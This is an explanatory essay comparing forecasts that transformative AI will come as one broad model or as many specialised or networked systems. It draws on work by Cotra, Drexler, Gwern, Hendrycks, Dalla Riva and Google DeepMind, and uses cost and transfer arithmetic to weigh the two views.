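# The form of the first transformative AI systems: one broad model or many specialised ones

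## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, for instance by greatly speeding up science and technology. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and what form it will take. Some expect one broad model that is competent in many fields and with many kinds of data, while others expect a collection of narrower systems, each very good at its own job.

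A laboratory looking for a new drug could use a single model to read the published papers, design an experiment and direct a robot arm to run it, with the same trained network handling every step. Or it could use a language model to read the papers, a second program to predict the shapes of the proteins, a third to plan the experiment and a fourth to control the robot. Both approaches might lead to the same drug, but they depend on different lines of research, and progress towards one is only weak evidence of progress towards the other.

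### Transformative AI, general intelligence and superintelligence

"Transformative AI" began as a term of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

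- AI systems can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- A technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

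Karnofsky had in mind changes on a larger scale than policy reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. His colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it. This may be partly because the term describes consequences, whereas related terms describe what an AI can do, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out. Neither definition specifies how many models are involved or what data they handle. Karnofsky deliberately left this open because he wanted to include AI whose impact comes from a fairly small number of domains, such as a system that accelerates a few important sciences and is limited elsewhere.

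The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, but people use it for several different capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again independently in 2001. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts current definitions into four families, according to whether they count tasks, look for learning that carries over to new tasks, list capabilities, or posit one unifying mechanism. Definitions also set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks,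 and concedes that no single person has such intelligence.

Companies use the term AGI even more loosely. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, declined to call the same model AGI. For the question of form, the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is the most useful, because it covers only mental abilities and leaves motor skill to be judged separately. Below, AGI has that meaning unless a named author uses another.

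Superintelligence is the most demanding of the three. Karnofsky and Hendrycks et al. both follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The weaker term *superhuman* means better than the best human experts at a stated task or range of tasks. A Go program can be superhuman but far from superintelligent. Likewise, AI could be transformative before it is general if it is superhuman at the right tasks.

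### How these systems are built

Almost all prominent AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *weights*, of which the biggest models have billions or trillions. Training uses a score, called the *loss*, that measures how badly the network does on examples. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower this score, makes the changes, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the score, but they don't write the rules that the finished network follows. Aguirre argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do that task better than people.

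The *transformer* is the network design behind most current language models. Software first cuts the input into small units called tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or slices of sound. The network turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, it updates every list with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to those that its training has made relevant. A transformer can process anything that engineers can express as tokens, so one model can handle text, pictures and audio together, and researchers have also tried the design on protein sequences and robot movements.

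*Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict tokens in a huge body of data. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the loss for that token is −log *p*, which is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. Aguirre notes that predicting text well takes many different abilities, because people have written about so many different things, so this narrow-looking objective produces a surprisingly general system. He estimated that training leading models in early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

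Developers then adapt the network. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the network's attempts are scored, for example by a human rater, a test of whether a program runs, or the result of a game, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These methods can produce both broad and narrow systems. A Go program and a chatbot can both be neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, and they differ mainly in the range of data and rewards used to train them.

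After training, a model can be used as an *agent*, meaning that it takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, for example by editing files until a program passes its tests. The *harness* is the software around the model that manages its memory, runs its tools and calls it again with the results.

### Four dimensions on which forecasts differ

*Breadth of skill* is the range of tasks that a system does well, as distinct from how well it does each one. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme rates the two separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises its grades: "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a virtuoso in one narrow field. Broad systems tend to be very good at some tasks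 and weak at others that people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57 per cent of AGI overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

How much such gaps matter is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest component, and warn that an AI that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would still be severely limited. On Karnofsky's account, a gap matters only if it blocks the few skills the transformation depends on.

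*One model or several* refers to how a system is built. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) contrasts single models with systems of multiple interacting components. Inside one network, the training algorithm can trace an error back through every layer and adjust all the weights together. A system made of separate models, search tools and written prompts has connections that this calculation cannot pass through, so engineers improve it in other ways, such as having a second language model criticise the prompts.

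The best-known picture of a single transformative model comes from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in which a company trains one "scientist model" with general research skills and then deploys many copies across the sciences. She contrasts this with Eric Drexler's proposal of many specialised AI services. The single model was a simplification, and Cotra wrote that she actually expected more specialisation and division of labour between models.

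A *modality profile* lists the kinds of data a system takes in and produces, and how well it handles each. Text, images and sound are the usual entries. Burnell and colleagues also mention touch, smell and temperature as candidates, which would help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing, and lidar, a laser-ranging sense that people lack. They think a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably brings some benefit. They also want evaluators to test combinations of modalities, since a model that handles pictures and speech separately may still fail to use them together.

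*Physical ability* means acting reliably on the material world. Authors disagree about whether general intelligence requires it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the DeepMind scheme treats physical interaction as adding to generality but doesn't require it. *Physical AI* (2026) aims for "physical AGI", a system that can solve unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains as well as capable humans can, without being redesigned for each task. Physical ability is easy to confuse with modality. A network that outputs robot movements may still drop a test tube, and a model that outputs only text can accomplish a lot in a laboratory if a technician follows its instructions.

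Four familiar kinds of system show how freely the dimensions vary.

| System | Breadth of skill | One model or several | Modality profile | Physical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold | One scientific task, at a very high level | One main network, fed by a database search | Protein sequences in; three-dimensional structures out | None |
| Chatbot that accepts images | Very wide but uneven | Often one network | Text and images in; text out | None |
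| Coding agent | Mostly software work, though the model inside is broad | One broad model in a harness, sometimes several copies | Text, code and sometimes screenshots in; code and commands out | None |
| Robot controller (a vision-language-action model) | Handling objects, mostly in settings like those of its training | One network, sometimes with a separate planner | Camera images and written instructions in; movements out | Yes, within limits |

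The robot controller is still narrow even though it handles three modalities, and the chatbot is far broader despite having no body. A forecast that "AI will become general" could therefore be right on one dimension and wrong on another.

### Where one system ends and another begins

If a broad model working on a drug sends a protein sequence to AlphaFold and reasons from the structure it gets back, the two could be counted as one system or two. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) would class the combination as a compound system because it joins a language model to an external component. Further pretraining or fine-tuning alone would not make a language model a compound system. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole, including any built-in tools, as a single system. They argue that developers often do not disclose the inner workings, that the parts may be hard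 to separate, and that a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, since a model then gains intelligence from its harness much as a person might seem to gain it from a calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They use the term "capability contortion" for a workaround that hides a weakness, such as a model using a search tool to look up facts because its own recall is unreliable. On that view, the broad model with AlphaFold attached still lacks its own knowledge of protein structure.

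The choice of boundary can change a result greatly even without a second model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent at maximum reasoning effort with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The score was 98.6 per cent with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar increase from the same two features for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

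ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A broad model that builds its own narrow tools while working does not fully match either picture of the laboratory.

Counting the trained networks is enough to classify most of these cases. A *broad model* is one trained network used for many unrelated kinds of task. It is still one model when its harness gives it a calculator, a search engine or a program it wrote. A *specialised system* is one trained or built for a single field or task. A *composite system* is a set of models or agents, with tools, that complete tasks together. A broad model and a separately trained predictor that it relies on form a composite system. So do a thousand cooperating copies of one network, though that system contains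 only one broad model. Cotra's scientist model is harder to classify when its copies are trained further in different fields, because their weights then diverge.

Removing a component is a better test of where the skill lies than the count, which does not show it. If the drug search fails without AlphaFold, the specialised predictor was supplying the superhuman part. If the search only slows down, the broad model was supplying it.

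### Why the form matters for a forecast

Someone who expects one broad model should watch for *transfer*, meaning improvement at one task from training on another. They should also watch whether the leading models gain new modalities without getting worse at the old ones. If they expect specialised systems instead, they have reason to follow each field separately, and it matters much less to them whether the best protein predictor can also hold a conversation.

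The choice of definition most affects the date of transformative AI when it determines whether robotics is required. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. If Recursive AI is enough for transformation, clumsy robots might delay it very little, because much of that research happens on computers. If transformation requires Replacement AI, its date could depend on the slowest branch of robotics.

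Karnofsky's science condition is somewhere in between. Taken strictly, "all the necessary functions" of a chemist include work at the bench. But he also allowed that people and AI might make faster progress together than AI could alone, and a laboratory with human technicians could start well before the robots are ready. Forecasting questions differ on whether AI must do the physical work, so two published dates for "general AI" can be years apart even when the forecasters agree about how fast the technology is moving.

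## Arguments that one broad model comes first

In 2022 Cotra described how a company could build her "scientist model" using only existing methods. Her imaginary company, Magma, trains a network called Alex to do everything a scientist can do from a desk, including searching the internet, writing emails and code, using design and mathematics software, talking to collaborators, and training further AI models. For simplicity, Alex takes in an image of a computer screen and puts out keystrokes and mouse clicks. These few kinds of input and output cover a wide range of skills because so much research work is done with a screen and keyboard.

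### How Magma trains Alex

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate what a person would do after a given series of observations. Magma could take examples from screen recordings and keystroke logs on its employees' laptops. By the end of this stage, Alex behaves roughly like a person using a computer, whereas an untrained network would press keys at random.

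Then comes reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Each attempt, or *episode*, is a string of steps. At every step Alex receives an observation and takes an action, and at some steps it also receives a reward. Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … (up to the end of the episode)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps later, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

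Cotra called the recipe "human feedback on diverse tasks". People would reward a correct answer to a mathematics puzzle, and reward it more if it came quickly. For software, the reward could combine running speed, the number of bugs and reviewers' opinions of the style. For business advice, it could depend partly on how reasonable the advice sounded and partly on the results when people followed it. People could also defer to an automatic score, such as the result of a game, where they trusted it.

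Cotra considered this the most straightforward route because each part of it had already worked in some earlier system. Next-word prediction had produced GPT-3, AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had begun its training by imitation, and human ratings had taught models to follow instructions. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to pay people to write and judge tasks could have started immediately. The tasks would have to be harder and more varied than before, and the data and network better. She didn't expect events to follow this outline exactly, but she thought the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely it was to arrive in roughly this way.

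### The objection that the recipe could not work

One machine-learning researcher replied that the recipe had approximately no chance of producing a system that could do science by itself. Such a system would have to generate new ideas and judge which were good, and people find it hard to give accurate feedback on either. A research project may also take thousands of steps and yield one clear result at the end, which gives the training algorithm little information about which steps mattered. In 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked mainly on short tasks with frequent, accurate rewards. The researcher expected the recipe to produce research assistants that were useful in the way AlphaFold is, and thought most people in the field agreed. Cotra had the opposite impression from her own conversations.

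Leading developers have since followed much the same sequence of prediction, imitation and reinforcement. OpenAI built ChatGPT that way in 2022. The source of the rewards later changed in an important way. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (2025) learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and R1's rewards for reasoning came mostly from automatic checks of answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Another reply to Cotra had suggested that mathematics might escape the objection, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics in 2025 fit that suggestion.

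Training has therefore relied less on human judgement and more on automatic scoring than Cotra expected. It's still unclear whether the recipe can teach a model which research ideas deserve years of work, because a reliable score for that may take years to obtain. But the estimate near zero depended on the assumption that models would remain unable to learn long tasks with rare rewards, and that assumption has proved wrong for tasks where success is easy to check.

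### Shared structure between skills

Cotra's account of how language models generalise offers a reason for a company to prefer broad training to training for one job. A network that predicts only wedding announcements from one newspaper can memorise them. If it has to predict many kinds of text only fairly well, crude statistics of word use may be enough. Neither shortcut gives high accuracy on many kinds of text at once, so training for that favours more general principles, such as how objects move, what causes what, and how people react. The network can then use those principles in situations it never saw in training. Cotra contrasted this with programs such as AlphaStar, which arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences from a single game.

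Small experiments support the idea that models can learn unlabelled structure from prediction alone. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) trained tiny transformers on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, without labelling which code was balanced. He varied how much of the training code kept its brackets, then tested whether the models predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The gap in average loss was −0.002 when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did.

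Still, those models learned about brackets from brackets, which requires much less transfer between subjects than learning chemistry from poetry would. In another of Dalla Riva's experiments, models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did even worse on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an undeciphered script.

The argument for breadth depends on how much knowledge different skills share. Suppose each skill requires some knowledge that all the skills share, which takes *S* units of compute to learn, and some of its own, which takes *P*. Training *n* separate systems takes *n*(*S* + *P*), while training one system for everything takes *S* + *nP*, so the broad model saves (*n* − 1)*S*. This saving is large if *S* is large, as it probably is for law and history. If *S* is close to zero, breadth saves almost nothing, and the skills may compete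 for capacity in the network. Finding out which case applies to a given pair of fields requires experiments that measure transfer.

### Research that crosses fields

Cotra imagined Alex working on chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and machine learning itself. Even a single project in one of these areas takes several skills. Someone developing a battery has to read papers, run simulations, write code, interpret failed tests and persuade colleagues to change the plan.

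A very good specialised system can speed up such a project only so much. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, applies to people who supervise machines. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and a machine makes that step *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

If structure prediction takes a tenth of the time in a drug project, a system that makes it instantaneous speeds up the project by only about 11 per cent. A tenfold speed-up requires removing 90 per cent of the time, and a hundredfold speed-up 99 per cent. An AI that transforms science by accelerating it therefore has to cover nearly every slow step, including the dull ones. This does not apply when a specialised system makes possible something that nobody could do before at any speed, because the old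 division of time no longer holds.

This is a good argument for breadth in the whole system but a weaker one for putting that breadth in a single network, since a composite system could use a different model for each step. Cotra accepted that Eric Drexler's design of many specialised services might spread planning across models that could each plan well only in a narrow domain. The case for one network then depends on how much information is lost between the parts. If a chemistry model passes on only its best candidate molecule, for example, the planning model has no information that the second-best was almost as good and much easier to make. A broad model would have both facts available at once. Engineers can reduce the loss by letting the parts exchange long written explanations, as human specialists do, though this takes time.

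### Systems that act and choose their own information

Gwern's essay is mainly about a different contrast, between *tool AIs*, which give answers and leave the action to people, and *agent AIs*, which take the actions themselves. Google Maps is like a tool AI in that it suggests a route and a driver follows it. Some people concerned with AI safety had hoped that developers would stick to tools, but Gwern argued that competition would push developers towards agents.

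Part of the reason is speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, though people still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other team made a mistake.

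Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. In an invented example, a program has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it receives samples at random temperatures, each labelled solid or liquid, it needs on the order of 1,000 before some are likely to fall that close to the melting point. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. In simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern's own example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

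The essay also contains a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer, as a tool does, so it can match the tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and looks far enough ahead for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. Gwern acknowledged that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. Critics of the essay replied that even systems that act get most of their intelligence from prediction on huge fixed datasets. They also pointed out that a program that picks its own training examples is still far from one that acts freely in the world.

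AlphaGo is an agent and extremely narrow, so the case for agents is not by itself a case for breadth. But broad training can help an agent get its first rewards. Gwern notes that random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, leaving nothing to learn from. A network that presses keys at random has the same problem with a software project. Pretraining on broad data makes its early attempts sensible enough that some succeed, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. An agent can learn Go without this pretraining because the rules limit the moves and every game produces a winner. Developers who want agents for open-ended office or research work have a much stronger reason to begin with a broad model.

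AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Spreading the cost of training

A company pays for training once and can then run the same network for any number of customers. Cotra added that the chips used to train a large model can later run a great many copies of it. Whether one broad model is cheaper than several specialised systems depends on how many uses the training cost is spread across.

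The figures here are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A broad model costs $1 billion to train and is good enough for every use under consideration. A specialised system costs $40 million and serves one use. The two approaches cost the same when

number of uses = $1,000 million / $40 million = 25.

Now suppose that a company can also fine-tune a specialised system from the broad model for $2 million.

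| Number of uses | One broad model | Specialised systems, each trained from scratch | Broad model plus a fine-tuned version for each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $40 million | $1,002 million |
| 10 | $1,000 million | $400 million | $1,020 million |
| 25 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| 50 | $1,000 million | $2,000 million | $1,100 million |
| 100 | $1,000 million | $4,000 million | $1,200 million |

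For a company that has to pay for the broad model itself, fine-tuning only raises the break-even point from 25 uses to 27. But once the broad model exists, the next use costs $2 million by fine-tuning and $40 million from scratch, so a customer who licenses the model saves money if the fee is below $38 million. Under these assumptions, the broad model comes first and most specialised systems are fine-tuned from it. The first transformative system could be one of those specialised systems. Cotra's scenario allows for this, since copies of Alex can specialise through further training after they leave the laboratory.

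Cheap fine-tuning is plausible only if the broad model already has most of the knowledge and skills the new job requires. A model that has never processed molecular structures may need expensive new training before it can predict them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt forecast in 2023 that developers would include such data in the original training. Doing so would reduce the need for new training later.

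Running costs can reverse the result. If each answer costs five cents from the broad model and one cent from a specialised one, the difference over a billion answers is $40 million, which cancels the whole saving on training for that use. The calculation also gives all uses equal weight. If superhuman skill at chip design were enough to set off a transformation, a company could buy that one skill for $40 million and ignore the other 24 uses. The cost argument is strongest when the transformation needs many skills, or when revenue from ordinary commercial use has already covered the cost of the broad model.

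### The generalist advantage theorem

Dalla Riva has proved a result that he calls the "generalist advantage". It concerns what a model has to keep track of in order to predict well. A *world state* is a hidden fact that affects which words come next, such as whether a patient's infection is bacterial or viral. A model's *encoding* specifies which states it treats differently. If it merges two states, it has to make the same prediction for both. The lowest average loss that any use of the encoding can achieve is then

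lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess.

The excess is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence that measures how much the correct predictions for the merged states differ, averaged over the training contexts. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that have the same correct predictions in every training context.

Suppose the two infections are equally common and produce identical temperature charts. A specialist that predicts only temperature charts can encode them identically without losing accuracy. In prescription notes, though, the next word is always "antibiotic" for the bacterial infection and never for the viral one. A model using the specialist's encoding can do no better than give "antibiotic" a probability of 50 per cent. Its excess loss is therefore −log ½, or about 0.69, while a model that distinguishes the infections would have none.

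The theorem applies to an equal mixture of any number of tasks. For a fixed encoding, the excess on the mixture is the average of the excesses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so a generalist with zero excess on the mixture has zero excess on every task and matches each specialist on the specialist's own task. If a specialist has merged two states that another task distinguishes, the generalist does strictly better than that specialist on the other task.

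To get this result, Dalla Riva assumes that the same frozen weights serve all the tasks and that whatever uses the encoding does so in the best possible way. The theorem therefore covers a *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates different parts of one network for different inputs, but not a model with separately fine-tuned weights for each task, such as the descendants in the cost calculation.

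The assumption most likely to fail is that a generalist with zero excess exists. Suppose one field requires a model to distinguish four cases, another requires it to distinguish four different ones, and any case in the first can occur with any case in the second. A specialist needs four codes, but a generalist needs 16. If the available networks have room for only ten, they can be perfect specialists in either field but not perfect generalists. Dalla Riva proves more generally that some excess is unavoidable when every available model merges at least one pair of states that the training data distinguish. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the generalist matches any specialist. Real networks can often store independent features more compactly than as a list of 16 codes, so the shortage may be less severe than in this example.

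Pressure towards simple encodings can have a similar effect. Dalla Riva models it as a penalty, β, on complexity, so that a model keeps a distinction only if it improves prediction by more than β times the complexity it adds. For a model trained only on prescriptions, telling the two infections apart improves prediction by 0.69 and adds 0.69 of complexity, so the model keeps the distinction for any β below 1. If prescriptions are one task among 100 and no other task uses the distinction, the average improvement falls to 0.0069 while the added complexity stays the same, and a β of 0.02 is enough to remove the distinction. Real training doesn't minimise this exact quantity, and Dalla Riva uses his small models to test theory and doesn't claim they describe the leading systems. The example still suggests how a broad model could lose rare distinctions that matter a great deal to one profession.

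Even when all the assumptions hold, the generalist only matches each specialist at that specialist's task. A composite system that sent every question to the right specialist would match the generalist on every task. The theorem supports a single network only when it is hard to tell which specialist a question should go to, or when one question requires knowledge from several specialists.

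## Arguments that many specialised systems come first

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI would reach and then exceed human ability as a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each question would go to the right specialist, and no single service would need general intelligence.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In this account, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translation is a service, and so is the route planning that one part of a self-driving car does for the rest. Complex services call on simpler ones. A program that designs aircraft might use one service to simulate airflow, another to calculate stresses and a third to interpret the customer's request.

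"Specialised" here describes a service's task, which can be narrow even when the service has broad knowledge. For example, a translation service only turns one text into another, but Drexler expected it to do this better if it had a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering.

His account of where new services come from starts with the premise that developers will be able to automate human tasks bit by bit, which most people who expect transformative AI already accept. AI research and development consists of human tasks, so developers will be able to automate it in the same way. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to define the options to search.

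Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. With mature services, the work might go like this:

1. A service that interprets requests asks the hospital how it will use the predictions and which records are available.
2. A design service proposes several ways to build the predictor, reusing existing components where it can.
3. A training service builds the candidates and measures their accuracy.
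4. Separate reviewing services look for errors and security holes, and the hospital picks a version.
5. Once many hospitals use the predictor, a monitoring service collects its mistakes and the development services train a better one.

The predictor does not develop anything or modify itself. Drexler thought it more efficient to separate developing a system from using it, because a central developer can learn from every copy in use. A fleet of self-driving cars, for instance, can supply millions of miles of driving experience a day. Many earlier accounts of superintelligence had instead described a single agent that acted in the world and rewrote its own code.

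The general ability then belongs to the whole collection. Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services that includes developing new services meets that definition, even if each service is narrow. He pictured the range of possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles on it, with similar tasks close together and broader services covering more of the floor. If no existing service covers a request, a second layer of systems can train a new one on demand. A third layer, automated AI research, is slower and more expensive, and handles tasks that need a new kind of system.

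Something still has to find the right tile. Drexler suggested turning each task into a list of numbers *q* and each service into a list *k*, and comparing them by

similarity = *q* · *k* / (|*q*| |*k*|).

The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. Software then picks the service with the highest similarity. An existing algorithm could already find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds, so speed was not an obstacle. Producing lists whose closeness predicts good performance is much harder, because a question that looks like chemistry can turn out to depend on patent law.

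He expected specialisation because many bodies of expert knowledge barely depend on one another. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately and in parallel, and would gain little by merging the daily work. In the earlier formula for training costs, he thought the shared part, *S*, was often small. He also pointed to a 2017 translation network that sent fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small "expert" subnetworks, which came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them those roles. But the subnetworks were all trained together as parts of one network, so the example equally supports division of labour inside a broad model.

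### Drexler's revision after large language models

In his report, Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default" and doubted that one system could generalise across the whole of human knowledge. A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, and that general agents now seemed easier to reach than he had expected.

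He thought the rest had held up well. Developers were still adapting models to particular jobs with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He expected the leading systems to use several models even for language tasks, with the most versatile services interpreting what people wanted and coordinating the other models.

The revision keeps the organisation of the 2019 account but changes the order of events. Narrow services originally accumulated until the collection as a whole was general, whereas now a broad model comes early and developers derive many of the services from it. That is a large concession on the question of which form comes first. The spread of AI services since 2019 is also hard to count as evidence for the original account, because nearly any commercial use of a broad model is a service in Drexler's sense.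 The 2019 account is more distinctive, and easier to test, where it implies that separately trained specialists will do the difficult parts of important work.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), presents a version of this idea with language models in mind. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, a broader definition than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers only mental abilities.

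Their starting point is the uneven profile of current models. If different agents have different gaps, a group could cover more ground than any of its members. Their example is a financial report:

- Agent A coordinates the work and writes the final summary.
- Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
- Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.

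The group can produce the report and, by assumption, no member can do so alone. But what the members lack is mostly tools. One broad model with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could do all four jobs, and it would still be one model under the definitions used here. The example would support specialists better if agent C had a skill that the others could not get from a tool.

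Tomašev and colleagues also observed that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours or more. That limit on single agents was one reason to expect groups of agents to accomplish more, but it has risen quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list an AI-assisted project that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

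#### The price of a specialist

The economic argument for many specialised systems is that the best general model is too expensive for most tasks. A business that sorts invoices doesn't need a system that can also do research mathematics, so it buys a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce large numbers of specialised agents, and software called *routers* to assign each job to an agent. Progress would then come largely from better routers. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a custom specialised model might still cost slightly less.

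Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a general model that costs ten times as much as a specialist would within two years cost less than the specialist does today. The specialist gets cheaper too, so the ratio between their costs may not change, but the difference in money shrinks. For a job worth $100, it hardly matters whether the AI costs ten cents or one cent, though it still matters to a company processing a billion invoices.

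The price argument is a good reason to expect many specialists in routine use. It is a weaker guide to which systems will do the work that transforms science, since a laboratory choosing its next experiment has more to lose from a bad choice than from an expensive answer. It also does not show that the specialists will be independent of broad models, since Tomašev and colleagues describe the cheap agents as fine-tuned, which means that a broad model had to come first.

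#### Standards that connect the agents

A group of agents is useful only if they can find one another and exchange work. Two published standards help with this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to communicate with one another. Without such standards, engineers have to write a new connection for each pair. Connecting fifty agents to one another would require 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 connections, while with a shared standard each agent needs only one.

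Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. If getting agents to work together stays difficult, the network will be sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow dense very quickly. General ability could also jump suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for coordinating agents, because the agents would already have the skills and lack only a way to combine them. However, the same standards also help a single broad model by giving it access to more tools.

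#### People in the gaps, and signs of arrival

A patchwork of specialised agents might include people. Agents could hire a technician to move samples between machines or pay an expert for a narrow judgement. Tomašev and colleagues admit that with enough human help the patchwork hypothesis becomes trivial, since a group of people with some software can already do what people do. They would still count a mixed group as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and handled the coordination, and people did only narrow or physical jobs. Since people could do the physical work, this kind of patchwork could arrive before capable robots.

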